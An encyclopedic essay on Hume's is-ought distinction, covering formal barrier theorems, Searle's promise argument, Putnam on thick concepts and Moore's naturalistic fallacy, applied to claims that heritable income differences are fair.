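# The is-ought distinction and the use of scientific findings to justify the status quo

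## Facts, norms and the argument from a finding to a social arrangement

In moral philosophy, the is-ought distinction separates claims about how things are from claims about how they ought to be. Its best-known statement is a paragraph by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, at the end of a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The distinction matters outside philosophy because people often move from "is" to "ought" without noticing. This happens easily with findings about human biology. A scientist reports that men and women differ on average in some trait, and a listener concludes that the present division of jobs is as it should be. Sometimes the scientist intended that conclusion, and sometimes an opponent read it into the report. Either way, someone has drawn an inference, and its parts can be laid out and checked.

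### Descriptive and normative claims

A descriptive claim states how things are, were or will be, but not whether that is good or required. An example is "the last bus leaves at eleven". A descriptive claim can also be false, such as "the moon consists of cheese". A normative claim states what is good, right, just, permitted or required, such as "the last bus ought to leave later" or "you may smoke here". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* contrasts the descriptive claim "charity relieves suffering" with the normative claim "one should give to charity". Many people accept both without noticing a gap between them, but someone could accept the first and reject the second because they think relieving suffering is the state's job.

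Grammar is a poor guide to whether a claim is descriptive or normative. "Slavery is wrong" is normative even though it uses "is" rather than "ought", while "the parcel ought to arrive by Friday" is usually just a forecast. Reports of moral opinion cause more confusion. "Most voters think inheritance tax unjust" is a descriptive claim, which a pollster can check by asking voters, but the result doesn't show whether the tax is unjust.

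Some words describe and evaluate at once. To call a jailer cruel is to report, roughly, that he makes people suffer, and also to condemn him for it. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", a label that goes back to Bernard Williams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish". To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the agent put herself ahead of others. "Healthy" is a less obvious case. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova points out that definitions of health, well-being and freedom rely on a normative standard, and she calls empirical generalizations about them "mixed claims". "Exercise keeps people healthy" is a mixed claim because a trial can measure blood pressure, but somebody has to decide which states of the body count as good. Alexandrova wants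 principles for using mixed claims legitimately rather than a science without them. That seems right, since medicine would be of little use without a concept of health.

Mixed words also give some reason to doubt the distinction itself. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must, to be consistent, accept that it is rude. Since "rude" condemns, a norm seems to follow from a plain fact. A common reply applies the same reasoning to "lewd". An overt sexual display would have to be lewd, and therefore bad in a way, yet someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word can accept the description and refuse the condemnation without contradicting herself. This reply may not be decisive, because "lewd" may apply to the display even if she rejects the word, just as "prune" applies to a dried plum even if someone refuses to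 call it one.

Whichever side is right in that exchange, readers of social research have reason to check its vocabulary closely, because a single word that both describes and evaluates can bring a norm into what looks like a plain report. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "unequal in income" as a descriptive term, alongside "square" and "wombat". This may surprise anyone used to hearing "unequal" as a complaint, but a statistician who reports that incomes are unequal has not yet called them unfair.

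### Validity, and premises left unsaid

An argument offers some claims, its premises, in support of another, its conclusion. It is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Validity concerns only this connection, so a valid argument can have a false premise, as in "All fish can sing; a trout is a fish; so a trout can sing." To show that an argument is invalid, we only need to describe a possible case, however odd, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

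In *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), the philosopher Charles Pigden gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife." The conclusion follows from the meaning of "bachelor" and not from the argument's form, since "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form and is invalid. Adding the premise that a bachelor is a man who has no wife makes the argument valid by logic alone. Pigden calls this premise an analytic bridge principle, where "analytic" means true by definition.

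In conversation, people leave out premises that are not definitions. Someone might say, "There are nuts in this cake, so you shouldn't give any to Sam." The speaker assumes that nuts make Sam ill, which is descriptive, and that one should not feed people things that make them ill, which is normative. A normative premise that links a descriptive finding to a normative conclusion is a bridge premise. Nobody listening minds that the speaker left it out here, because they all accept it. Leaving it out becomes a problem when the audience would have objected to the premise if the speaker had stated it.

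### What Hume noticed

Hume's paragraph closes Book III, Part I, Section I of the *Treatise*, a long attack on the rationalist view that reason alone discovers right and wrong. Samuel Clarke, one of these rationalists, thought it as irrational to deny that killing an innocent person is wrong as to deny that three times three is nine. Hume answered with a case of wilful murder. He wrote that however you examine it, you find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and no vice until you look within yourself and find a feeling of disapproval.

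Hume introduced the observation almost as an afterthought. In every system of morality he had met with, the author starts by establishing that God exists or by remarking on human affairs, in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not". "This change is imperceptible; but is, however ..." Hume wrote, "last" here meaning greatest. He asked authors to notice and explain the new relation, and to give a reason for what "seems altogether inconceivable", how it can be deduced from others entirely different from it. He thought a little attention to this would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

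Hume's is-ought passage is among the most disputed in his work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. Most twentieth-century readers took him to mean that no moral conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises, a thesis R. M. Hare and others call Hume's law. Pigden holds a modest version of this reading. Logicians of Hume's day commonly taught that the content of a valid conclusion is already present in the premises, so a conclusion containing "ought" requires a premise containing it. Hume could take that as obvious, which would explain why he gives no argument for it. It would also explain his boast about vulgar systems of morality. The orthodoxy held that one could demonstrate moral truths from self-evident axioms. Hume believed he had already shown that no substantive moral claim is self-evident, which left only the hope of deriving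 morality from non-moral axioms. On this reading, the passage rules that out too.

Alasdair MacIntyre rejected this reading in 1959, arguing that Hume himself moves from facts to moral conclusions and so can hardly have forbidden it. On this view, when Hume writes that the step "seems" inconceivable, he means only that it looks that way until somebody explains it. He then explains it in the next section of the *Treatise*, "Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense". There he holds that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of", and that a character is virtuous because contemplating it gives a particular kind of pleasure. Some interpreters conclude that Hume required feeling only for the original discovery of virtue and vice. On their reading, someone who has acquired those ideas through feeling can then reason to a moral conclusion from facts about how character traits affect observers.

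Hume's treatment of what he called the monkish virtues is a good test of whether he followed his own law. In a later book he classed celibacy, fasting and self-denial as vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to the person who has them and to others. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Hsueh Qu argues that this apparent step from fact to norm depends on a missing premise, that whatever qualities are harmful and disagreeable in this way are vices, and shows that Hume had stated very similar principles just beforehand. With that premise, the argument derives a norm from a fact and another norm, which Hume's law allows. MacIntyre had anticipated this move and dismissed such a premise as a "compressed definition" rather than a moral principle. Qu's reading is more convincing, because Hume presents the principle as something he learned by observing which qualities people praise and blame, and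 he admits some doubt about it, which would make little sense if it were his own definition. Qu also goes further than most defenders of Hume's law, arguing that because Hume generally used "deduction" for any kind of inference, the is-ought paragraph rules out merely probable arguments from "is" to "ought" as well as strict ones.

Osmola and Załuski, in *"Is" and "Ought" in Hume's and Kant's Philosophy*, note that some interpreters read Hume more mildly, as simply recommending great caution. The choice between these readings matters less for arguments about society than the amount of scholarship suggests, because on all of them it is a mistake to move from "is" to "ought" without offering any support for the step.

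Hume's authority does not settle the question, though. Elijah Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, shows how far the pages before the is-ought paragraph depend on a theory of meaning in which an idea gets its content by resembling whatever caused it. On that theory, the idea of vice can only be about a feeling of disapproval, because it resembles that feeling and nothing in the murder. Philosophers no longer accept the theory, and Millgram suggests that they should reconsider which side carries the burden of proof. Pigden's logical point does not depend on the theory, however, whatever refinements the formal proofs require. Nor does the point imply that morality is mere feeling. If a valid argument can never yield anything of substance that was missing from its premises, the gap between "is" and "ought" is one instance of a general rule and leaves open whether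 there are moral truths. Textbooks often confuse this gap with G. E. Moore's separate thesis that nobody can define "good" as some other property.

### Heritable incomes and fair incomes

Consider now an argument of the kind that comes up in disputes over biology and inequality:

> Differences in income are partly heritable. Therefore they are fair.

"Heritable" is a technical term for variation that is statistically associated with genetic differences in a particular population at a particular time. If the finding is correct, the premise is a true descriptive claim, but the conclusion, which contains the word "fair", is normative.

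If a country's laws reserved all well-paid jobs for people with brown eyes, income differences there would be partly heritable, because eye colour depends heavily on genes. Hardly anyone would call those differences fair. Even if someone did, inferring fairness from heritability would be invalid, because a blue-eyed citizen could accept that the differences are partly heritable and deny that they are fair without contradiction.

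The argument therefore needs a bridge premise, and the simplest one makes it valid at once:

> Differences in income are partly heritable. Whatever differences in income are partly heritable are fair. Therefore differences in income are fair.

The argument is now valid, but the new premise is not true by definition, as the one about bachelors was, and the country of the brown-eyed is a counterexample to it. A defender will want a better premise, perhaps that differences are fair when they arise from inherited talents in open competition. Many people believe this, and it deserves serious consideration, but the defender must then show that the differences did arise that way. Heritability alone is not enough to establish whether genes affect income through talent or through how employers treat people who look a certain way, or whether the competition was open. The original finding also included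 the word "partly", so the repaired argument covers at most part of the differences.

An opponent can start from the same finding and add a different bridge premise, that differences people did nothing to bring about are unfair. Nobody chooses their genes, so incomes are unfair to the extent that they depend on genes. This argument can be made as rigorous as the defender's. The two sides may agree on every result in genetics and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what is fair. The finding still matters, since both arguments would lose their factual support if it were false. But a person who dislikes the conclusion "therefore they are fair" can accept the finding and ask the defender for the premise that connects it to fairness, without attacking the geneticist.

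Leaving the normative premise unstated mainly helps preserve the status quo, meaning the existing distribution of wealth, rank, rights and roles, and the institutions that maintain it. Existing arrangements continue without anyone arguing for them, as when employers pay much the same wages next month because nobody has acted to change them. Someone who wants a new tax has to say publicly what should happen and why, and opponents can dispute the "should". Someone content with present arrangements can just report that income differences are partly heritable. Because he hasn't said what ought to happen, he can seem to be only relaying the science, and anyone who objects seems to be objecting to science. Yet keeping a tax at its present rate needs justification as much as doubling it does. There may be a good justification, since change takes money and effort and sometimes goes badly. But that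 argument also relies on a norm about which risks are worth taking, and its defender ought to state it.

Reformers make the same mistake in the other direction. "Incomes are more unequal than they were a generation ago, so the government must reduce the gap" is no more valid than the argument from heritability. It needs a premise about how much inequality is acceptable, or about what governments are for. Some critics of the biological defence of inequality make a subtler version of the mistake when they reply that income differences are not heritable at all and are therefore unjust. The differences may be unjust, but a pay gap that owes nothing to genes could result from theft or from one sister choosing to work longer hours than the other. A critic who rests the whole case on the absence of genetic influence has conceded that the fairness of an income depends on genes.

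## Whether an "ought" can be deduced from an "is"

The argument from heritable incomes to fair incomes is invalid as it stands, but it is harder to prove that no argument from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion can be valid. In 1949 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior thought this followed from the old rule that a valid argument adds nothing to its premises. By 1960 he had changed his mind because he had found counterexamples that use only the ordinary logic of words like "or".

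Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out the best known of them as a dilemma. It needs two arguments, slightly reworded here. One of them adds an "or":

> The English drink a lot of tea. Therefore either the English drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

An "or" sentence is true as long as at least one of its sides is true, so the argument is valid. The other argument takes the same sentence as a premise and removes the "or":

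> Either the English drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The English do not drink a lot of tea. Therefore all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, whether or not its premises are true. If the "or" sentence is normative, then the argument that adds the "or" goes from a plain fact about tea to a normative conclusion. If the "or" sentence is not normative, then the argument that removes the "or" has only non-normative premises and a normative conclusion. In either case, one of the two arguments is a valid deduction of an "ought" from an "is".

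An obvious reply to Prior's dilemma is to introduce a third category of sentence. Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that Prior needs every sentence to be either moral or non-moral, so his dilemma is a false one if some are neither. But sentences that mix the two make up a large part of moral thinking. For example, "If you borrowed the money, you ought to repay it" is equivalent to "Either you did not borrow the money or you ought to repay it." If Hume's law did not cover such sentences, someone could deduce that conditional duty from facts alone without breaking the law, then add the fact that you borrowed the money and conclude that you ought to repay it.

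### Words that make no difference

In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) answers Prior by rewriting his examples with hedgehogs. "The English drink a lot of tea" entails "Either the English drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs." The conclusion seems to be about hedgehogs although the premise does not mention them, yet nobody thinks we have learned anything about hedgehogs. Prior's trick therefore has nothing to do with morality. If it refutes Hume's law, it also refutes the general idea that valid arguments add nothing new. Pigden plans to repair the general idea and derive Hume's law from it.

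Pigden calls an expression in the conclusion of a valid argument vacuous if the argument stays valid when we replace that expression throughout the conclusion with any other of the same grammatical type. "Ought to be shot" is vacuous in the conclusion about tea, since the argument would still be valid with "are hedgehogs" or "ought not to be shot" in its place. Pigden's theorem is that any predicate that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises is vacuous.

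To prove this, suppose a valid argument has the word "fair" in its conclusion but not in its premises, and that replacing "fair" with "green" would make it invalid. Then some interpretation of the words makes the premises true and the new conclusion false. Keep that interpretation, but give "fair" the meaning it gives "green". The premises are still true because they do not contain "fair", but the original conclusion is now false. The original argument is therefore invalid, which contradicts the supposition.

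The result depends on whether the replacement is made throughout the conclusion. Another of Prior's examples goes from "Undertakers are church officers" to "If church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent." If we change only one "ought to be reverent", the argument becomes invalid, and Prior concluded that "ought" was essential to it. If we change both to "are hedgehogs", the argument remains valid. Pigden thinks Prior's one-at-a-time test is poor because it would count most of the words in a logical truth as essential to it.

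With Pigden's theorem, we can resolve the dilemma by distinguishing the "or" sentence's role as a conclusion from its role as a premise. Its moral content makes no difference to the validity of the argument when the sentence is a conclusion drawn from tea-drinking. The moral content does matter when the sentence is a premise, because we cannot change it there and keep the same conclusion. We can also use the theorem to test the argument about incomes. If a finding that does not mention fairness entailed that income differences are fair, by the same logic it would also entail that they are unfair.

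However, the proof works only for words that logicians are free to reinterpret, such as "hedgehog", and not for logical words such as "or" and "all". Many logicians treat "ought" as a logical word. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "it ought to be that" behaves much like "necessarily" and has its own laws. A common one is that whatever is obligatory is permissible. "If Ann ought to leave, she may leave" then follows from any premise, even a purely factual one, and replacing "may" with "must not" would make the argument invalid.

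Pigden replies that there is no such logic, only principles that many moralities happen to share. He cites Martin Luther, who held that God foreknows everything necessarily. It seems to follow that every human act is necessary, yet God forbids some of them, so people have duties they cannot fulfil. This view may be bad, but it isn't self-contradictory, and Pigden infers that even "ought implies can" is not a law of logic. Gillian Russell (2022), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, objects that this sense of "logic" is too strict for the dispute. Everyone accepts that if it is raining, then rain is possible, although the basic logic Pigden allows does not include the word "possible".

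Gerhard Schurz, in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), accepted "ought" as a logical word and examined the predicates within its scope. He proved for a very wide range of deontic logics that if "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid inference but not in the premises, those predicates can be replaced with any others and the inference remains valid. Pigden illustrates the result with a duty to smite the godless. If plain facts entailed a conclusion containing that duty, they would also entail matching conclusions in which the duty is to smite the godly or to leave the godless alone, so the "ought" would give no guidance. *Is, Ought, and Cut* (Gratzl and Pavlović, 2023) uses a different method to prove a related thesis for several deontic logics, that purely descriptive premises never yield a purely normative conclusion except trivially.

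Schurz's general proof covers only logics that have no built-in principle linking what ought to be with what is. "Ought implies can" is such a principle, and most people find it plausible. It implies that if Ann cannot be in two places at once, it is not the case that she ought to be. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this looks like a normative conclusion drawn from a fact about what is possible. Schurz dealt with such logics separately, but Russell wanted one theorem that would cover them too.

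### Russell's barrier

Russell defines a normative sentence by what could make it false, regardless of its wording. Logicians test arguments with models, which are small, fully specified states of affairs. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every model in which its premises are true. Each of Russell's models contains one or more possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. One is the actual world, and at least one is ideal, which she calls "superb". "It ought to be that people keep their word" is true in a model if people keep their word in every superb world, and "People may keep their word" is true if they do so in at least one superb world.

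Now keep the worlds, the facts in each of them and the choice of actual world, and change only which worlds are superb. Russell calls this a shift. A sentence is normative if there is a model in which it is true and a shift of that model in which it is false. Premises are descriptive if, taken together, no shift can turn them from true to false. Her theorem is then as follows:

A normative conclusion does not follow from descriptive premises unless it is true in every shift of every model in which the premises are true.

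To prove it, suppose the "unless" condition fails. Then some model makes the premises true, and some shift of that model makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they remain true after the shift. The shifted model therefore makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid.

Two worlds are enough to see how this works on Prior's examples. In world A the English drink a lot of tea and nobody harms the New Zealanders. In world B the English drink little tea and somebody has shot all the New Zealanders. The table gives the truth of each sentence for each choice of actual and superb world. (Making both worlds superb gives the same results as making only A superb.)

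| Actual world | Superb world | The English drink a lot of tea | All New Zealanders ought to be shot | The "or" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | true | false | true |
| A | B | true | true | true |
| B | A | false | false | false |
| B | B | false | true | true |

The crude argument "The English drink a lot of tea, so all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is invalid. If A is the actual world and the ideal world changes from B to A, the premise stays true but the conclusion becomes false.

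The "or" sentence counts as normative because, when B is actual, changing the ideal can make it false. But the premise about tea is true only when A is actual, and then the "or" sentence is true whichever world is ideal. The argument that adds the "or" therefore falls under the "unless" clause. The premises of the argument that removes the "or" are true together only in the bottom row, and changing the ideal there from B to A makes the "or" sentence false. Those premises are therefore normative when taken together, so the theorem does not apply to them.

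Ann's case also falls under the "unless" clause. If there is no world in which she is in two places at once, no choice of superb worlds can include such a world, so no shift can give her the duty.

Every model counts as a shift of itself, so a conclusion meets the theorem's "unless" condition exactly when it follows from the descriptive premises. The theorem therefore rules out only arguments that were already invalid, but it does describe the exceptions. Descriptive premises entail a normative sentence only if, given those premises, the sentence would be true whatever the ideals were. Facts alone can never favour one set of ideals over another. To deduce from genetics that incomes are fair, someone would have to show that they are fair by every possible standard, including the standards of people who think them unfair.

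Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, had earlier proposed a law without exceptions. They counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it is true, some change of ideals would make it false. Prior's "or" sentence fails that test and is not descriptive either, so their law did not cover it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, raised the further problem that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". In Russell's models it does, since what is true in every world is true in every superb one. Limiting the law seems better than denying such entailments, even if it makes the law less striking.

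The same pattern of proof yields other barriers, which few people dispute. One blocks inferences from particular claims to universal ones. Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, two of the Cambridge spies, fled to Russia. In a model that contains no other spies, "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true. If we add Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross, who stayed in the West, the universal sentence becomes false, although it is still true that Burgess and Maclean fled. Another barrier blocks inferences from the past to the future. Changing tomorrow's weather can make "It will rain tomorrow" false, but it can't change whether it rained yesterday.

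Prior's trick works against these barriers too. For example, "it rained yesterday" entails "either it rained yesterday or the sun will explode tomorrow." Nobody would use this inference to learn about the sun, and Russell uses the comparison to argue that Hume's law deserves the same careful restatement as the other barriers. Pigden explains in his review of her 2023 book that the barriers to universal and future claims hold there without an "unless" clause, because she tests premises and conclusion together, but that the clause remains for Hume's law.

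### Searle's promise

Logic is not the only thing that might carry someone from "is" to "ought". Definitions might do it as well, as they carry us from "bachelor" to "has no wife". Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried this with the word "promise". His derivation has five lines, in outline:

1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
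3. Jones has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

The step from line 1 to line 2 assumes that the circumstances were right, for instance that Jones wasn't acting in a play, which seems to be a matter of fact. Searle justifies the step to line 3 by holding that to promise is to take on an obligation. For lines 4 and 5 he adds the condition that other things are equal.

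James and Judith Thomson attacked the addition of "other things are equal" in 1964. Other things are equal only if nothing cancels or outweighs Jones's obligation, such as a relative who will die without the five dollars. Whether anything outweighs an obligation is a moral question, so the argument now has a moral premise. This is a good objection to line 5 as it stands, but Pigden notices that Searle can still conclude that Jones ought to pay if nothing cancels or outweighs the obligation. That is a substantive moral claim even though it is conditional.

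R. M. Hare's more fundamental reply, in the same year, was that the derivation works only for someone who already accepts the institution of promising, and therefore the norm that people ought to do what they have promised. Pigden supports this with the case of William Godwin, who wrote in 1793 that a promise never creates a duty, because you ought to do what is just and avoid what is unjust whatever you have promised. Godwin's view is eccentric, but he plainly knew what promises were. If a competent speaker can deny that promises bind, the claim that they bind is not true by definition.

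Hardly anyone today rejects promising, which makes the norm behind it difficult to see. The norm is easier to see in an institution that has died out, such as duelling. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring Catholicism into Britain, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. The code of the time obliged Winchilsea to fight or apologize. A derivation like Searle's would start from the words of the challenge and conclude that Winchilsea ought to fight or apologize. Many people at the time thought duelling barbarous and would have granted only that he ought to do so according to the rules of duelling. Likewise, the definition of a promise shows only what Jones ought to do according to the rules of promising.

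Searle saw the danger that any institution could then impose duties on anyone. He answered that obligations depend on consent, and Winchilsea had not consented to the challenge. Pigden replies that people have often believed themselves bound without consenting. Orestes, in Greek legend, had a duty to avenge his father and a duty not to kill his mother, and he had agreed to neither. Even if consent distinguished promises from challenges, Searle would still need the claim that people ought to do what they consented to, and Godwin could reject that as well.

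Searle also considered the objection that an anthropologist could go through the whole derivation without endorsing anything, reporting only that Jones did what these people call promising and that, according to them, he ought to pay. Searle replied that his lines, taken literally, are not reports of anyone's opinions. That is true, but it doesn't help him much. If "Jones has promised" commits the speaker to thinking that Jones has a real obligation, then line 2 is already normative and does not follow from the sounds Jones made. If it only describes local rules, then line 5, taken as a real "ought", does not follow from line 2.

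The defence of existing arrangements depends heavily on whether an "ought" can be deduced from an "is". Most institutions assign duties, and a correct description of serfdom, for example, includes the labour that serfs owed their lords. If describing an institution were enough to show that people ought to do what it requires, an accurate description of any social order would justify it.

### Putnam on words like "cruel"

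Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), questioned whether we can sort premises into descriptive and normative ones. He started from thick concepts such as "cruel". If a historian writes that a king was exceptionally cruel and that his cruelty provoked several revolts, this reads as ordinary causal history, but the word "cruel" also condemns the king.

Defenders of a sharp division usually reply that "cruel" has two parts, a description such as "causes great suffering" and an attitude of disapproval. Putnam doubted that anyone could state the descriptive part separately. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person into a life of dissipation that wastes the gift may be very cruel even if the victim never feels pain. We need to understand the point of condemning cruel acts to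 know which acts to group together, so someone without that evaluative outlook would not know how to apply the word to new cases.

Putnam also argued that science depends on values of its own. Scientists prefer theories that are coherent, plausible and simple, and these preferences are judgments about what it is reasonable to believe. He did not deny that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some purposes, but he rejected the much stronger doctrine that the two never mix and that values, not being facts, lie beyond rational argument.

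The theorems can largely accommodate this. If "The king was cruel" is partly normative, then an argument from it to "The king acted badly" has a normative premise, and Hume's law allows it. But Putnam's argument does threaten the assumption that descriptive premises are easy to find. Russell's shifts hold all the facts in a world fixed while the ideals change, and with "cruel" it is unclear what to hold fixed. Much of history and psychology may mix description and evaluation in this way. A statistician can define "heritable" without deciding what is good, but defining "talented" or "antisocial" that way is much harder. The values that guide scientists in choosing theories, by contrast, are norms about belief, and nobody can get from "prefer the simpler theory" to a conclusion about wages without a further premise about wages.

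### What the theorems leave open

Many philosophers have taken Hume's law to show that there are no moral facts, or that moral judgments express attitudes and are neither true nor false (non-cognitivism). Pigden argues in his review that the theorems give non-cognitivism no support. We cannot deduce substantive claims about the future from claims about the past, for essentially the same reason that we cannot deduce substantive norms from facts, yet nobody concludes that statements about the future merely express feelings. Pigden's *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* makes the same point with an example about hedgehogs. The logical gap between premises that don't mention hedgehogs and conclusions about them is no sign of a deep divide between hedgehogs and other animals.

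Pigden once thought Schurz's theorem was more favourable to non-cognitivism because it depends on how "ought" works and not on logic in general. He changed his mind because the theorem also holds for "Ann believes that". Ann's believing something neither implies nor follows from its being true, yet reports of what she believes are true or false like any others. Non-cognitivism may still be right, but its defenders need other arguments.

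The theorems are also compatible with a tight connection between facts and values. Most moral philosophers accept supervenience, the view that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Some have worried that this refutes Hume's law, because the non-moral facts would then guarantee the moral ones. Pigden answers that a true principle linking the two, if there is one, may be necessary without being a truth of logic. Similarly, many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H2O, but nobody can deduce "The glass contains H2O" from "The glass contains water" by logic alone.

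Russell's proof considers a case in which the ideals change and everything else stays the same. Someone who believes in moral facts may think that this could never really happen, because the facts settle which worlds are ideal. They can still accept the proof, since validity depends on what logic permits and not on what is really possible. But their claim that the facts settle the ideals in one way and not another is then a substantive moral claim, and anyone who doubts it can ask them to defend it.

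Finally, the theorems concern deduction, and most good reasoning is not deductive. Magnus and Mandle (2014) make this point in *What kind of is-ought gap is there and what kind ought there be?*, using Russell's own parallel. Scientists rightly predict eclipses despite her theorem about past and future. Similarly, facts may support an "ought" in some weaker way even if it cannot be deduced from them. Gorgeous weather, for example, seems a good reason to go on a picnic, and few people would ask for a further premise.

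Ronald Dworkin argued in 2011 that deriving an "ought" from an "is" requires a moral premise. People infer from "Jack is in great pain and you could easily help him" that you have a duty to help. Dworkin said that this inference could not be a generalization from experience, because the earlier cases would have to include duties, which are already moral. Magnus and Mandle reply that scientists do more than generalize from past cases. For example, they infer that electrons exist from observations that don't include electrons.

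Magnus and Mandle think we can write out a non-deductive inference in two ways. A chemist who melts one sample of bismuth infers the melting point of all bismuth, but she does not do the same with wax. We can add a premise that samples of an element are alike in a way that samples of wax are not, or we can let her make the inference without stating that premise. Similarly, we can add "Nice weather is a reason for a picnic" as a premise, or let people infer directly from the nice weather that they ought to have a picnic. Magnus and Mandle think that logic doesn't require either one and that the choice depends on what is useful in the case at hand.

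Magnus and Mandle may be right about picnics. But a rule allowing us to infer "fair" from "heritable" would need as much defence as an equivalent premise, and a critic who rejected one would reject the other. The rule is also harder to argue with, because nobody has written it down. Where people disagree about the norm, as they do about incomes, the practical considerations Magnus and Mandle appeal to favour stating it as a premise.

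## Two meanings of "the naturalistic fallacy"

Searle tried to derive "ought" from "is" through the definition of "promise". A bolder attempt would start from the definition of "good". If "good" simply meant "natural", then "This is natural, so it is good" would be as valid as "Fritz is a bachelor, so he has no wife", and it would need no bridge premise. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no definition of this kind is correct, and he called the belief in one "the naturalistic fallacy". Most people who use the phrase today instead mean the inference that a thing is good because it is natural or because it exists.

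A person can make either mistake without the other. Someone who thinks that "good" means "commanded by God" makes Moore's mistake without caring about nature. Someone who trusts a herbal remedy because natural things are good may have no opinion about what "good" means. That bridge premise is false, since foxgloves are natural and poisonous, but she has not mistaken it for a definition.

### Moore's open question

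In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) compared "good" with "yellow". We can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but yellow has no parts to list. A physicist can describe the light vibrations that make us see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word, and people recognized yellow things long before anyone knew about the vibrations. Moore thought that goodness was also simple, and his answer to the question of what good is was that "good is good, and that is the end of the matter".

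Moore still thought that ethics should try to find out which properties good things share. Perhaps all good things are also pleasant, just as all yellow things send out a certain kind of light. The fallacy is to suppose that naming such a property tells us what "good" means.

His argument for this is in the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. Philosophers call it the open question argument, although Moore did not. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, sets it out in numbered premises, and a version with pleasure as the example goes like this:

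1. If "good" means "pleasant", then the meanings of the words settle whether pleasant things are good, as they settle whether pleasant things are pleasant.
2. The meanings of the words do not settle whether pleasant things are good. People who understand both words can sensibly ask.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The same is true of every other property that anyone proposes.
5. So nobody can define "good" as some other property.

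Moore applied this test to a more sophisticated definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. A smoker may crave cigarettes but wish he craved exercise. By this definition exercise is good and cigarettes are not, which seems about right. But we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire exercise. If the definition were correct, that question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire exercise?", and Moore observed that nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind.

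Moore also thought that definitions of "good" would make moral disagreement impossible. Suppose one philosopher defines "good" as "pleasant" and another defines it as "desired". If the second proves that people desire things other than pleasure, he has proved a psychological claim that doesn't contradict the first philosopher's view. They might be arguing about how most people use the word, but then neither has given anyone a reason to do anything. The same problem arises with words like "fair". If someone defines "fair wages" as "the wages that open competition produces", his claim that open competition produces fair wages is true by definition, and he is only reporting how he uses the term.

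### Spencer's evolved conduct and Huxley's answer

The book's second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, discusses Herbert Spencer, the most widely read of the Victorian philosophers who tried to base ethics on evolution. Spencer traced the development of conduct up to the stage at which many people have to live close together. He held that in the later stages conduct becomes less warlike and more industrial, and people stop injuring one another and start to cooperate. He concluded that conduct "gains ethical sanction" to the extent that it has these features.

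Moore replied that Spencer had argued only that such conduct is more evolved. Whether it is also better is an open question, and Spencer had left out the step that would answer it. Moore thought Spencer had failed to notice that "more evolved" and "better" were different ideas, not that he had knowingly defined "better" as "more evolved". This would explain why Spencer argued that the conduct was more evolved and then announced that he had proved it was better.

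Darwin's theory cannot supply the missing step, because "fittest" in Darwin's sense means only fittest to survive. If the earth gradually cooled, a species we think far lower than ourselves might outlast us. Moore was scathing about the idea that Europeans had shown themselves a higher race by outliving Native Americans, writing that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

Moore was fairer to Spencer than he is reputed to be. He admitted that Spencer most often recommended a different view, that life is good if it brings more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. On that view, more evolved conduct is better only if it is also more pleasant, which someone would have to show. Moore also allowed that a person could believe without fallacy that evolution has been progress, but that belief is an ethical judgment. To get guidance from it, we would have to decide one by one which products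 of evolution were improvements, and anyone who could do that would hardly need evolution as a guide.

Spencer still has defenders. Thompson (1999), in *Evolutionary Ethics*, argues that most recent philosophers have misread him as a cruel champion of the strong. Spencer expected natural selection to make people kinder, since parents who neglect their children have fewer who survive to become parents themselves, and Thompson reads even his opposition to the poor laws as concern for the poor. This may well be a better reading of Spencer, but his argument still doesn't show that "more evolved" means "better". That gap remains whether evolution ends in kindness or in cruelty, though it is harder to notice with kindness because readers already approve of it. Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, also thinks Spencer's tradition had more merit than its critics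 allow, but he rejects its premise that evolution is progressive, which he finds far from obvious.

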